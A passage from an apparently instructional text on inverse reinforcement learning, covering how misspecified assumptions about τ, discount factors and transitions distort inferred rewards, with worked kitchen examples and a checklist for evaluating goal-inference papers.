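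The inference assumes that the demonstrator knows the world. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave their agents full knowledge of the map, but they note that real people can be ignorant or mistaken. A woman who goes to A and then B may want to visit both in that order, or she may be searching for her keys and find them only at B. To tell which, the observer can show her where everything is before she sets off again. If she was searching, she will now go straight to B, so if she still goes to A first, ignorance doesn't explain it.

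The inference assumes that the observer has the right τ. In the kitchen grid, where the prior favoured tea by three to one and τ was 1, a step towards the coffee raised the probability of coffee to 71%. With τ at 4, the same step raises it to only 35%, so tea is still more likely. The observer should repeat the inference with several values of τ and report whether the most probable goal changes. Better still, he can tell the person what to fetch on a few practice errands and, knowing the goal, estimate τ from her mistakes.

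The method assumes that the propositions include everything that matters to her. The observer can detect a missing proposition when she behaves differently in situations he has labelled as the same. For example, she might fetch coffee on 16 of 20 cold mornings and on 6 of 20 warm ones. The difference is 3.7 times its standard error, so "cold outside" should probably be added to the propositions. Shehab and colleagues used this reasoning to separate the states of a reward machine, and the observer can apply it to the labels. He should choose in advance a few features to test, because if he tries fifty, some will appear to matter by chance.

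Goal inference assumes that the true goal is in the hypothesis space. Adding a "something else" hypothesis gives a warning when a demonstrator's steps are too surprising in total, but the total can look normal even if the true goal is missing. Suppose the inferred goal implies that she leaves the shortest path on 12% of her steps. The observer expects about seven detours in 60 steps, and he sees seven. If all seven lead to the window, they are probably not mistakes, but he can only discover this by checking where they go.

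### Which errors a Markov reward survives

These checks make the observer's assumptions more accurate, but not perfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that findings from psychology can keep improving a model of human behaviour, but that the model will always contain some errors. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

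Skalse and Abate worked this out for Markov rewards in the limit of unlimited data. The observer assumes one model of how a reward produces behaviour, but the demonstrator follows another. He infers a reward that would explain her behaviour if his model were right. This reward meets a weak standard if it has the same best policies as hers, and a strict one if it ranks all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors in his model are certain to leave the inferred reward good enough.

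| What the observer assumes | What is really the case | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax choices with some τ | Softmax choices with a different τ | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax choices | She makes other kinds of mistakes, but every action is possible and the best ones are most frequent | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| She always acts optimally | She does not | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
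| A certain discount factor | A different one | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Certain transition probabilities | Different ones | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

A wrong τ is harmless here because the softmax depends only on reward divided by τ. An observer who assumes τ is 2 when it is really 1 infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, but doubling every reward doesn't change any ranking. For the same reason, a wrong weight on the randomness bonus is harmless in the model that maximises reward plus that bonus.

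This does not apply to Act, where a step always costs 1. Doubling every reward would also double the cost of a step, which Act cannot express. The error in τ must therefore affect the probabilities of the goals, as it did with tea and coffee.

These guarantees hold only for the environment in which the observer watched her. Changing the starting place is safe, but changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor can make the inferred reward unreliable even if his model was exactly right, as in the example of the shop that stopped selling milk.

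### How a small error becomes a large one

The 2022 analysis only classified two rewards as equivalent or not, so it could not show whether a nearly correct discount factor gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. They proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

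The woman who likes being in the kitchen shows how this can happen. She gets 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, and her discount factor is 0.89, but the observer assumes 0.90. Potential shaping with −1,000 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall gives him another reward that fits her behaviour equally well:

| Step | Her reward | A reward the observer could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | −899 |
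| Stays in the kitchen | 1 | 101 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stays in the hall | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, staying in the kitchen is worth 1,010 under the inferred reward, and leaving for one step and coming back is worth 1,009. Staying is better by 1, as it is under her own reward. With her real discount factor of 0.89, staying is worth 918, while leaving for good is worth 1,000. A robot that planned with the observer's wrong discount factor would therefore stay, as it should, but one that planned with the correct factor would leave the kitchen and never return.

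Few observers would infer such a strange reward, and a prior that favours small or simple rewards would rule it out. The theorem describes only the worst case. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the set contains the true one. Their earlier paper gives an example in which only one transition carries any reward, so the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. A goal of reaching one place is close to this case, so it may be less fragile than a reward spread over many steps.

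Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. If a woman values tea 0.01 more than coffee and τ is 1, she chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If she values coffee 0.01 more, she chooses tea 49.75% of the time. An observer would need about 160,000 choices before the difference from one half was twice its standard error. Skalse and Abate prove that when all rewards are allowed, no continuous model of behaviour, including the softmax, can rule out large errors in the inferred reward from small errors in behaviour. However, their measure of distance between rewards ignores how strong her preference is, and she would lose only 0.01 in value each time a robot served her the wrong drink.

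They conclude that IRL should be used cautiously for learning what people want, and that researchers should examine the learned rewards. They also cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who showed that a wrong assumption about which options the demonstrator had can be catastrophic in some cases. Another paper they cite, by Armstrong and Mindermann, showed that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both a person's reward and her way of making mistakes from a single data set. That result is another reason to use practice errands with a known goal.

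*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a more favourable result by making a stronger assumption, that a single reward close to the true one explains what the demonstrator does in every environment considered. This covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective. It also covers a wrong level of randomness, provided the rescaled reward stays within the learner's size limit. In that case, the bound on how far the demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best, by the learner's standard, grows with the square of the relative error in 1/τ, so a 10% error gives a bound 1/25 as large as a 50% error does. But a single nearby reward may not explain a habit or a wrong discount factor, so the earlier warnings still apply.

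### Goals with memory

Both papers by Skalse and Abate deal with Markov rewards and with policies that depend only on the current state. A woman who wants coffee and milk fits this description only if the state also records what she is carrying. If it does, the results apply to the MDP with these enlarged states, and a wrong τ is again harmless as long as the observer considers all Markov rewards on them.

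However, he can make more mistakes with the enlarged MDP, because its transitions describe her progress through the task as well as her movements. If he forgets that tea also leads to "drink ready", the transitions are wrong, and the results give no guarantee in that case. Inferring a reward machine along with its rewards carries this risk throughout. This is an inference from the theorems, which do not mention reward machines.

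When an observer compares a short list of goals written in Act or LTL, he cannot infer a strange shaped reward, but small errors can still accumulate. Suppose his model overstates the evidence for one goal by 5% at every step. After 100 steps, the odds in its favour are too high by a factor of 1.05^100, or about 130. More data of the same kind makes him more confident but not more accurate. Simulations where the model is exact won't reveal this problem, so researchers should also simulate demonstrators whose discounting, habits or knowledge differ from what the method assumes.

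### A checklist for reading a new paper

1. What did the researchers compare the inferred goal with: other people's opinions, a known goal, later behaviour, or the result of acting on it somewhere else?
2. Who produced the demonstrations? If a program did, find out whether it chose actions by the same rule that the method assumes, and whether any test used a different rule.
3. Where did the candidate goals come from? Write down two or three plausible goals of your own and check whether the language can express them.
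4. Which demonstrations did the researchers leave out, and would the method have struggled with them?
5. Could a simple rule have done as well? For unfinished paths, try "she wants whatever she is walking towards". For complete ones, try "she wants exactly what she did, in that order".
6. Does the score require the whole goal to be right? A high correlation, or a true goal somewhere in the top five, can hide a wrong order or a missing alternative.
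7. How many separate choices did the demonstrator make? Thirty mornings of one routine may amount to a single choice.
8. Who chose the propositions, τ, the discount factor and the prior, and did they do so before seeing the results? Look for a test that varies each of them.
9. Did anyone try the goal in a situation where its closest rivals would call for a different action? If not, work out one such situation and what the inferred goal would have a robot do there.
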